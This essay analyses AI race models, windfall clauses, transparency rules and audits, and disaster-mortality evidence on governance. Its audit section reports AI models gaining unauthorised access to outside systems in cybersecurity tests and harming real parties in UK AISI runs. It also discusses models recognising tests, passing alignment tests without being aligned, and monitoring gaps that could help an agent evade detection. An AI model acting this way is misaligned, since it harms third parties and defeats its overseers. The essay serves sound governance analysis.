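The Armstrong race model doesn't include time, so it leaves out how danger builds up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the months between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Danger rises with the capability of the models and the speed of progress, but safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces both dangers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Otherwise, every lab keeps a valuable business and one also wins a commercial prize. Reaching the more advanced AI early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that gets there a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

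In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. This rule is close to a pause, because it cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power. If the rule could lengthen the period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

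Racing labs go faster than the common rule for two reasons. They are competing for the prize, and each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. Gan removes these forces one at a time to measure how much the contest matters. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If each lab first counts all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will run more risk for any given prize.

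The contest explains less when the race is less dangerous to begin with:

| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the extra risk, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The inputs are unmeasured judgements about a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so a strong contest is partly built into the model. If the risk from racing is 15%, the contest explains 35% of the gap when removed first, and if the risk is below about 12%, it explains none. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks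 of 5% to 10%, but argues that the risk from a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates. If that risk is only 5% to 10%, the model gives no support for blaming the prize.

Even if the prize is to blame for the risk, it matters how society takes the prize away. In Gan's model, cutting the prize by two-thirds and leaving the labs' other business alone lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. But suppose every lab gives up 5% of everything it ends up with, win or lose, and doesn't care about the recipients. Each lab's payoff at any speed is then 95% of what it would have been, so its best speed does not change. Giving up 50% would not change it either. To slow the race in this model, a levy must fall more heavily on the winner's prize than on whatever else the labs end up with, or the labs must value what the money does.

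Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, use another kind of model, in which developers copy whoever is doing best. If skipping precautions makes developers 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development spreads against the group's interest when its chance of causing a disaster is between 33% and 78%. These limits don't depend on the size of the prize as long as it is far larger than the income developers earn along the way, so halving an enormous prize would change little. Unlike the model with the windfall clause, this one doesn't include losers benefiting from the winner's donations.

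### Restraint, audits and open publication

In Gan's model, one lab achieves little by slowing down on its own. If it adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as the common rule would bring. The rivals still create most of the danger and still compete with each other. A voluntary promise by all three to slow down would not last, because each could gain by speeding up again. A binding rule would solve this problem, but an agreement between competitors on how fast to do research may raise questions under competition law.

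Safety audits do not remove the incentive to hurry. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by moving 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would again race faster and lose between 26% and 34% of the benefit. Gan does not model how well the audits would work, so these results concern only their effect on the race.

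Sharing discoveries does much more than sharing money to make developers careful. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead. A lab that did more research would speed up its rivals as well as itself, so it would add danger without gaining an advantage. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to. This requires complete and immediate publication, because a delay gives the publisher a head start and private research brings back the reason to race. The model also does not account for foreign rivals reading the findings, which they could do.

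### Would everyone sign, and would the winner pay?

The windfall clause in Bova's model takes effect only if every competitor signs. This prevents free-riding, because if one firm refuses to sign, the others aren't bound either. In the worked example, both firms have good reason to sign. Under the 65% clause, the second firm's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.70, mainly because the leader no longer risks a disaster.

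Requiring every firm to sign also lets any one of them block the agreement. In the example, the leader would reject any clause if it considered the donation more than about 71% as bad as a disaster. A leader so far ahead that it was already fully safe would gain nothing from signing, though in the model its refusal would do no harm. Getting foreign companies to sign is harder, since no single government can press all the competitors to join. Agreement may be difficult even within one country. When Altman suggested his plan for a public fund, Quartz reported that it was unclear whether any other companies would agree.

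If only some companies sign the clause, investors may prefer those that don't. O'Keefe and his co-authors take this objection seriously, because the more public-spirited companies would then have less money to compete. They suggest paying the donation in shares and letting new investors claim windfall profits first, which would protect fundraising. But they say the clause may not be worth pursuing if bad incentives prove unavoidable.

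The winner must also keep its promise to share profits after it succeeds. Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who is ahead, because they would still benefit from a safer race. Once a firm has won, however, it no longer has that incentive and would only lose money by paying. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that such a company would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and might look for loopholes or bribe and threaten judges, lawmakers and witnesses.

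A promise to share profits won't make a rival more careful if the rival expects the winner to break it. If both firms in the example think there is only an even chance of being paid, a 65% promise has the same effect as a certain promise of about 33%, and the leader's safety level is 0.55 instead of 1. This form of redistribution therefore depends on governance, since it needs courts that can make a company pay even when it is richer than most states. Handing over shares in advance requires less trust, because the recipients already own them. A small equity pledge might therefore influence rivals more than its size suggests, though it would still be small.

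The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize like money. Developers may race for power or fame, or because they believe a rival would use AI badly. Suppose half the value of winning is power that the winner cannot share. Giving away half the money then gives away only a quarter of the prize, and the leader's safety level is 0.51 instead of 0.72. A developer who thinks that only its own staff can build AI safely would have little reason to slow down even if it had to donate all its profits. Merging projects or agreeing on common aims would be more likely to help in that case.

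A badly written clause could even make the prize larger. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that chief executives would in practice decide where the donations went. A chief executive who owned 10% of a company would lose some personal profit but might gain control of half the company's profits, to spend on favourite causes. Rivals with different politics would then have more to fear from losing. To represent this in the race model, suppose the winner values the donation as much as its own profit, while the loser considers it 80% as bad as a disaster. Giving away half the prize then lowers the leader's safety level from 0.40 to 0.31.

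The post's remedy is to fix the beneficiaries in advance. O'Keefe and his co-authors already want separate bodies, secure from improper influence, to distribute the money. The post's author doubts this would be enough, because managers would probably have a large say in setting up any trust. The dispute is over who controls the fund, and a clause that left this unsettled would be risky.

### Sharing with rivals and sharing with society

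Profit-sharing slows a race by making losing less harmful to developers, and it can do this without making society more equal. Two labs could each buy 40% of the other. The loser would then profit from the winner's success and have less reason to cut corners, while the money stayed with the same wealthy shareholders. The forum post lists investors in all AI companies as possible beneficiaries, though it says this would probably violate competition law. Its author adds in a comment that "inequality is actually advantageous" for slowing the race, because it gives more of the benefit to the executives and investors whose decisions matter most.

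Reducing inequality can also leave the race unchanged. A government could tax every lab's profits at the same rate and give the money to the poor. Society would be more equal, but the labs would race as before unless they cared where the money went. If developers would rather the money went to poor families than to a rival or to a government they distrust, an egalitarian fund would have a lower w than other funds and would do more for safety. But some developers may prefer to fund science or their own country's army.

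Inequality between developers can make a race safer. In the Armstrong model, a larger lead lets the front-runner take more care. In Gan's model, going from three equal labs to four would spread power more widely but raise the risk from 75% to 81%, while having only two would lower it to 53%. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated developers who compete with their neighbours in a network and copy successful ones. Unsafe development was about as common when all developers had the same number of neighbours as when everyone competed with everyone. It was less common in almost every setting when a few developers had many connections and most had few. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority. But these are inequalities of capability and connection,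 so the results do not imply that countries with large gaps between rich and poor would build safer AI.

Sharing is also not a precondition for safety in these models. In the Armstrong race, a leader whose lead is at least as large as its enmity is fully safe without sharing anything. In Gan's main scenario, the common rule reduces the risk from 75% to 6% while the labs keep the whole prize. The rule needs an authority that can bind every lab, so it depends much more on governance than on equality.

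## Does openness make AI development safer?

A shared limit on the speed of AI development works only if someone can tell whether each lab is keeping to it. This is one argument for transparency, but its effect depends on who gets the information. Rivals who learn about each other's progress find out how close the race is. Auditors and regulators can check whether a company's precautions work, and they can usually keep its secrets. Publishing information lets the public put pressure on companies and governments, but rivals and criminals can read it too.

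### What rivals learn

Armstrong and colleagues used their race model, in which teams give up safety for speed, to work out what happens as teams learn more about each other. For two teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
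| 0.2 | 0% | 12.0% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing can't tell when lowering its safety level would change the result. With two teams, lowering it by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by only x/2, and winning is worth at most e more than losing, where e is enmity. The cut also adds a risk of x to the half of all races that the team would have won anyway. Since e is never above 1, the expected gain is never larger than the expected loss. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 20% even in ignorance, because each team expects to win only a fifth of the races and so loses less by lowering its safety level.

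Real labs know something about their own abilities, so the last two columns matter more. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the teams' capabilities are 1.80 and 1.75. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader feels secure and takes full precautions. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that it is ahead by only 0.05, and its safety level falls to 0.10. Openness has the opposite effect if the capabilities are 0.70 and 0.10. A leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.47, because a team that weak can win only against another weak team and so has to allow for a close race. If it knew it was ahead by 0.60, it would take full precautions.

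Public knowledge therefore makes close races between strong teams more dangerous and lopsided races between weak teams safer. When enmity is low, even a small lead is enough for safety, so dangerously close races are rare and openness is safer. In the table's example, this is true when enmity is below about 0.29. Giving away half the prize, which lowered enmity from 0.5 to 0.28 in the windfall example, would be just enough to make it safer for these two teams to know each other's capabilities.

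The result also depends on how much a small advantage matters. In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins, however narrow the margin. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) adds luck and finds that public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge once small leads no longer decide the race. Today's labs sell competing models side by side, so a small lead doesn't seem to decide the current race. That could change if AI began to speed up a lab's own research.

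### When rivals can respond

In both of those models, each team decides only once. It can't respond when a rival speeds up, so knowledge can't help to enforce an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can respond to each other over time. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g < 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at a rate λ. Otherwise there is no risk. Until a disaster strikes, a firm with capability A and a rival at B earns exp(αA − βB), with α > β, so its profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

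Suppose both firms start level with safety knowledge. If both *pace*, advancing at speed g, they run no risk, and their future profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times their starting profit, where r is the rate at which they discount later profits. If both race and λ is constant, profits grow faster but could end at any moment, and they are worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times starting profit. Pacing is worth more if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). Below that limit, the firms can't sustain pacing. Above a higher limit, (1 − g)α, a firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, so the firms can't sustain permanent racing. Between the limits, both pacing and racing can last, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

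Labs often use a model internally before outsiders know about it, which Fudenberg and Koh represent as a lag between building a model and releasing it. Each firm paces as long as its rival's released models are consistent with pacing, and races otherwise. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. The table uses values from one of the paper's examples (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5) and a constant λ of 0.9. In one unit of time, a racing firm's profit would grow about sevenfold if its rival made no progress.

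| Lag before the rival notices | Value of secretly racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

If the lag is longer than 0.61, a firm gains by cheating and pacing fails. If λ is 0.6, the longest workable lag is only 0.09, because the firms have less to fear from racing. If λ is below 0.5, pacing fails however quickly the firms detect cheating, and if it is 1 or more, pacing can survive any lag. So openness is not a precondition for restraint in this model, though it matters a great deal when the danger is moderate. It also does not guarantee restraint, because two firms that each expect the other to race will race whatever the lag.

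These results are compatible with Armstrong's. Fudenberg and Koh's firms start exactly tied and know it, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong's model. They can still hold back because each would notice if the other sped up, whereas Armstrong's teams learn only how close the race is and have no way to act on it together. This suggests that labs should agree on a pace before they reveal how close they are, or at least do both at once. Neither model includes rich and poor citizens, so this argument applies only to governance, not to social equity.

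Faster detection can also backfire when firms only partly trust each other. In an earlier model from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't restart, and its rival may be reckless and never stop. Better monitoring then gives each firm more reason to keep going until the other has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a larger improvement brings it back.

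Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator based inside each company could track and report its progress. The evaluator could confirm that a firm is keeping to a set pace without revealing its methods to other firms, which would avoid much of the conflict between openness and trade secrets.

### What auditors have found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried out parts of this role at Anthropic. In May 2026, it judged that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported a conclusion about AI that automates research, and it expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026). Anthropic's next report, in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February.

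In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October. They had only the internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, people who read only the published report would have trusted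 the monitoring too much.

METR had much wider access for its next assessment, including extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In both reviews, outsiders with private evidence accepted Anthropic's overall rating but were less reassured than the company about something important. This is evidence that auditors add information, but it does not yet show that they prevent accidents.

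There is more direct evidence that preparing for an audit can uncover faults. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

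Outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI has since widened the monitoring's coverage.

Evaluators make mistakes too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on the incident and no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

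Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to hold Anthropic to account, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. METR has criticised Anthropic publicly in its reviews, which partly answers the concern about independence, but the concern about authority remains because Anthropic still decides what METR may see.

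### What the rules require

Current rules also treat these audiences differently. The table summarises their main disclosure duties.

| Rule | What companies disclose | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model | The public | $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 53 | Serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
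| EU AI Act | A summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model | The public | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents on request and, for the most powerful models, serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Audit reports on internal controls | A committee of the company's own board | None |

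Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face the law's heaviest duties, so damage to its reputation may deter such a company more than the fine. The EU's penalties are far larger, and the European Commission has been able to impose them on makers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

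The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter give the regulator, the AI Office, a safety framework and a report on each of those models. They have to publish summaries only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so most of the detail goes to the regulator.

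The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 relies on AI companies to police themselves. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it with President Trump. They promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check those controls, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility of later turning these steps into law.

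Formal reports depend on a company's willingness to describe its own faults, so the law also protects employees who report them. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and only if they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking. EU whistleblower law now covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects a wider range of workers, including contractors, and sometimes protects people who go to the press.

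### What reaches the public

AI companies became less open between 2024 and 2025, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall partly reflects new criteria and newly included companies, so it exaggerates the change in behaviour. Because the index measures only disclosure, IBM's high score doesn't show that its models are safer than those of companies that reveal less.

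In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. But people outside the companies often can't examine the evidence needed to judge this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers had to take the reasoning largely on trust.

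Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that private judgements of this kind are a poor basis for safety standards. Researchers have not settled on a test that an auditor could use to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. If the evidence were public, other researchers could challenge the auditor's reasoning and work towards such a test. Anthropic's reason for redacting is also serious, because in a race, information that speeds up a rival can add to the danger. A company could reduce this conflict by giving the full evidence to several competing evaluators and publishing the details once rivals could no longer gain much from them.

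### Leaks, paperwork and power

Disclosure can also help criminals. A public list of the gaps in a lab's monitoring could help a thief steal a model, or an AI agent avoid detection. SB 53 therefore lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Companies can also delay disclosing a fault until they have repaired it, when criminals can do little with it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on cybersecurity, notes that Anthropic used its August report to disclose an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The company had earlier missed the gap, and disclosing it led the company to raise its past estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

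Another danger is that reporting becomes a formality. SB 53 requires large developers to write their own safety frameworks and penalises them for breaking those frameworks, so a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. METR found the evidence on misalignment in Anthropic's 186-page August report inadequate. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether good results on alignment tests show that models are aligned, because training may only have taught them to pass the tests.

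Even complete openness may not be enough if nobody can interpret what a company discloses. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares frontier models with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its maker keeps the method secret, and any competent statistician could assess it if the maker disclosed the details. Recent frontier models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, and access to all their weights and training records doesn't solve that problem. The paper suggests that transparency will help less as models improve unless researchers also get better at understanding them. However, its evidence is one person's ratings of six oversight arrangements, and those that cover the most capable systems may simply have weaker institutions.

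Finally, somebody must be able to act on what they learn. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to stop a release. Trump has suggested a board of about ten people to watch over the companies that signed the accord, but he also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, a firm that discovers the other has broken the agreed pace can punish it only by racing too, which doesn't make either of them safer. A regulator with the power to halt development could punish a firm that breaks the agreement without starting a race.

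## Do less corrupt and more equal countries handle hazards better?

AI's record is too short to compare how well countries avoid AI disasters, but the records for earthquakes, floods and epidemics are much longer. In 2010, a magnitude 7 earthquake killed tens of thousands of people in Haiti, while one of the same magnitude in New Zealand killed nobody. If less corrupt or more equal countries consistently lose fewer people to such hazards, governance or equality probably helps protect people from hazards in general, and perhaps from AI too.

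### Corruption and collapsing buildings

Each stage of construction covers up the one before, so if a builder leaves out steel and bribes the inspector, nobody may notice until an earthquake. In *Corruption kills* (2011), Ambraseys and Bilham found that about 83% of deaths from building collapse in earthquakes between 1980 and 2010 occurred in countries more corrupt than their incomes would predict.

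Poor countries tend to be more corrupt, so the two researchers adjusted their measure of corruption for income. They took each country's average score on the Corruption Perceptions Index, which runs from 0 (highly corrupt) to 10 (no perceived corruption), plotted these scores against average income per person, and fitted a line. A country's *expectation index* is its actual score minus the score the line predicts. A country that scores 3 when the line predicts 4 has an index of −1, which means it is more corrupt than expected for its income. The 83% is the share of deaths that occurred in countries with a negative index.

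This adjusts corruption for income, but not deaths. A poor country below the line may lose many people because it is poor, and Ambraseys and Bilham warn that their result does not separate the effects of poverty and corruption. The 83% figure is also not adjusted for how many people live in earthquake zones on each side of the line. If 83% of those people lived in the more corrupt group, the figure would not be evidence that corruption increases deaths.

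A few earthquakes also account for much of the total. Collapsing homes killed about 18,300 people a year, or roughly 550,000 over the whole period. Haiti's earthquake accounts for about 15% of these deaths even at 85,000, a low estimate. Corruption matters most when a building is constructed, but the index began only in 1995. Japan had many deaths despite its wealth and low corruption because older buildings in Kobe predated its earthquake code. Ambraseys and Bilham themselves say their figures have "no predictive value".

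*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) covers several kinds of disaster in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Richer countries had no fewer disasters than poorer ones but lost fewer people. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

Countries differ in many lasting ways that a comparison like this can miss, such as their geography. Cevik and Jalles (2023), in *Corruption Kills*, reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself over time. Their data cover 135 countries from 1980 to 2020, although gaps leave between 88 and 117 countries in the main regressions. In simplified form, their model is:

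log(deaths per person) = β × last year's corruption + controls + country effect + year effect

Corruption is a survey-based score from 0 to 6. The controls include income, trade, urbanisation and hospital beds. The country effect removes a country's unchanging characteristics, and the year effect removes shocks that hit the whole world. The estimated β is about 0.021 and statistically significant, so deaths rise with corruption.

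Cevik and Jalles conclude that the most corrupt country in their sample would have six times as many deaths per person as the least corrupt, but their table doesn't seem to support such a large effect. Taken at face value, a β of 0.021 means about 2% more deaths for each point of corruption, and about 13% more across the whole scale. Corruption scores also change slowly, which leaves little variation within each country from which to estimate an effect.

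They also report that corruption has no significant effect in advanced economies, but the estimate for those economies is 0.019, close to the 0.021 for all countries, and is just less precise. The data therefore can't show whether corruption is harmless in rich countries, which matters for AI because many of its leading developers are there. For low-income countries, the estimate is 0.956 with a reported standard error of zero, which is so strange that the result deserves little weight.

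Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025), in *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*, report that democracy, good institutions and peace helped predict lower flood mortality between 2000 and 2018. But democracy may help only when officials can do their jobs. In one cross-country dataset, when institutions were good, disasters affected fewer people in more democratic countries, while democracies with poor institutions seemed to do worse than authoritarian states with similarly poor ones.

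*State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) finds that countries with larger public sectors are better at preventing extreme events from doing harm, and that countries that raise more of their revenue from income taxes are better at reducing the harm. The tax result could reflect either governance or equality, because collecting income tax takes a capable administration and the tax usually falls more heavily on the rich.

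### Trust and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic tested nearly every government at once. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues studied 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They first estimated what each country's infection rate would have been if its income, altitude, population density, seasonal conditions and likely past exposure to similar viruses had been average. They then tested separately whether each of 28 national characteristics was associated with these adjusted rates. With so many tests, some results would probably look significant by chance, so they divided the usual 5% threshold by 28 and required a p-value below 0.0018.

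The table gives the results most relevant to governance and equality. The last column shows the estimated reduction in global infections if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust, which is higher than the level in about three-quarters of the countries measured.

| Characteristic | Link with lower infection rates | Estimated reduction in infections (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in other people | Significant | 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%) |
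| Trust in government | Significant | 12.9% (5.7% to 17.8%) |
| Low government corruption | Significant, but smaller | Not given |
| Government effectiveness | Not significant | Not given |
| Electoral democracy | Not significant | Not given |
| Income equality | Not significant | Not given |
| Pandemic preparedness indices | Not significant | Not given |

None of these characteristics was significantly linked to the share of infected people who died. That share depended much more on age, which explained about 47% of the differences between countries.

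Trust and low corruption may have helped partly by raising vaccination rates. Among upper-middle-income and high-income countries, those with more trust and less corruption vaccinated more of their people. People in less corrupt countries also reduced their movement more.

Bollyky and colleagues call their study exploratory, and the estimated reductions assume that trust causes fewer infections, which a comparison of whole countries over one period can't establish. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people may have lost trust because their government had already handled the pandemic badly. The researchers also tested each characteristic separately, so the apparent effect of trust may come from something else that goes with it. The infection rates are themselves estimates, modeled from deaths, hospital records and reported cases. Adjusting for income, climate and similar factors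 left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained.

The preparedness result is still surprising, because governments had used these indices to find gaps in their defences. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low on preparedness but had low adjusted rates of both infection and death among the infected. Vietnam, a one-party state, and Taiwan, a democracy, both did well at preventing infections. So neither a high preparedness score nor democracy was needed to contain the virus during this period.

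### Does equality help?

Income inequality had no significant link with infections in the COVID data, although it was closely correlated with low trust in other people. Inequality may spread disease by destroying trust, but that would not explain the lack of a significant link. The researchers did not hold trust fixed when they tested inequality, so the link they measured should have included any effect that worked through trust.

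The result does not prove that inequality is harmless. The threshold for significance was strict, and adjusting infection rates for average income beforehand may have removed part of inequality's effect. Fewer countries also had data on trust than on inequality, so the two tests compared somewhat different groups of countries.

The evidence that more equal countries do better is stronger for disaster deaths. According to Costa (2011), Kahn's study of 73 countries also found fewer deaths where inequality was lower. A more recent study covered 573 major floods in 67 middle-income and high-income countries between 1990 and 2018. It measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100 for complete inequality. A Gini index 3 points higher was associated with 16% more deaths, after controlling for average income, the number of people living in the affected districts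 and other factors. Among the 28 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it was associated with 25% more. Average income made no significant difference in either the full sample or the OECD countries.

These results show a link with inequality even in rich countries. But the 95% confidence intervals run from 1% to 33% for all the countries and from 1% to 54% for the OECD, so the true effects could be close to zero. The analysis also lacked a measure of how well institutions had adapted to floods. If unequal countries tend to have weaker institutions, part of the apparent effect of inequality may be an effect of governance.

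Inequality makes floods deadlier partly because poor people may live in unprotected districts and lack the money to leave before the water arrives. When Hurricane Ida flooded New York in 2021, several people died in illegal basement flats. A government could prevent many such deaths with safer housing or help with evacuation, without changing the distribution of income much. Governments may also neglect a hazard that mostly threatens people with little power. They could well neglect the risk from an AI system that wrongly stops welfare payments, but they are less likely to neglect one that could start a pandemic, because it would endanger the rich and powerful too.

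### From natural hazards to AI

The earthquake studies measure how well countries protect people from a danger that no government causes. With AI, frontier labs create the danger, and it can cross borders. A country with honest inspectors and little inequality would still be at risk if a lab abroad lost control of a powerful model. The disaster studies are therefore better evidence about how safely a country can use AI than about whether its labs will develop AI safely.

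The COVID study is more directly relevant to one danger from AI. If a criminal used AI to engineer a virus, governments would again need people to accept vaccines and change their behaviour. Trust would probably help limit the damage, but it would not stop anybody from building the model or releasing the virus.

Building inspection is the closest parallel to AI development. An inspector who arrives after the concrete has set can't see the steel, and an outside evaluator of an AI model often depends on what its developer chooses to reveal. In both cases, a company can save money or time by hiding a weakness, and a dishonest inspector can let it. The parallel supports the claim that honest oversight contributes to AI safety. But a city can have honest building inspectors while other parts of its government are corrupt, so the parallel gives no reason to think the whole state must be honest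 before AI can be developed safely.

Frontier AI comes mostly from the United States and China. An average effect across 135 or 177 countries is weak evidence about any two of them, especially two as large and unusual as these.

Engineers have also had many earthquakes to learn from. After buildings collapse, they can find out why and improve the building code. Frontier models change quickly and have not yet caused a comparable series of disasters, so even a competent and honest regulator has less experience to draw on.

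### Counting AI failures

Researchers could avoid these analogies by comparing recorded AI failures across countries, but a failure is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it. Natural disasters can have this problem too, as estimates of the deaths in Haiti range from under 85,000 to 300,000. The problem is much worse with AI, because a faulty decision may leave no visible damage.

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) examined whether a country was less likely to have any recorded AI incident after its government moved more services online. Niu studied ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, comparing each country with itself over time. The measure of online services was the United Nations' Online Service Index, which runs from 0 to 1. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, which collects them from press reports and other public sources.

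A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident the following year. The index had no clear link with the number of incidents per person. Niu suggests that digital administrations may absorb failures internally, so fewer reach the public. The title compares this to imperial China, where officials who controlled the flow of documents could keep an emperor from learning what was happening.

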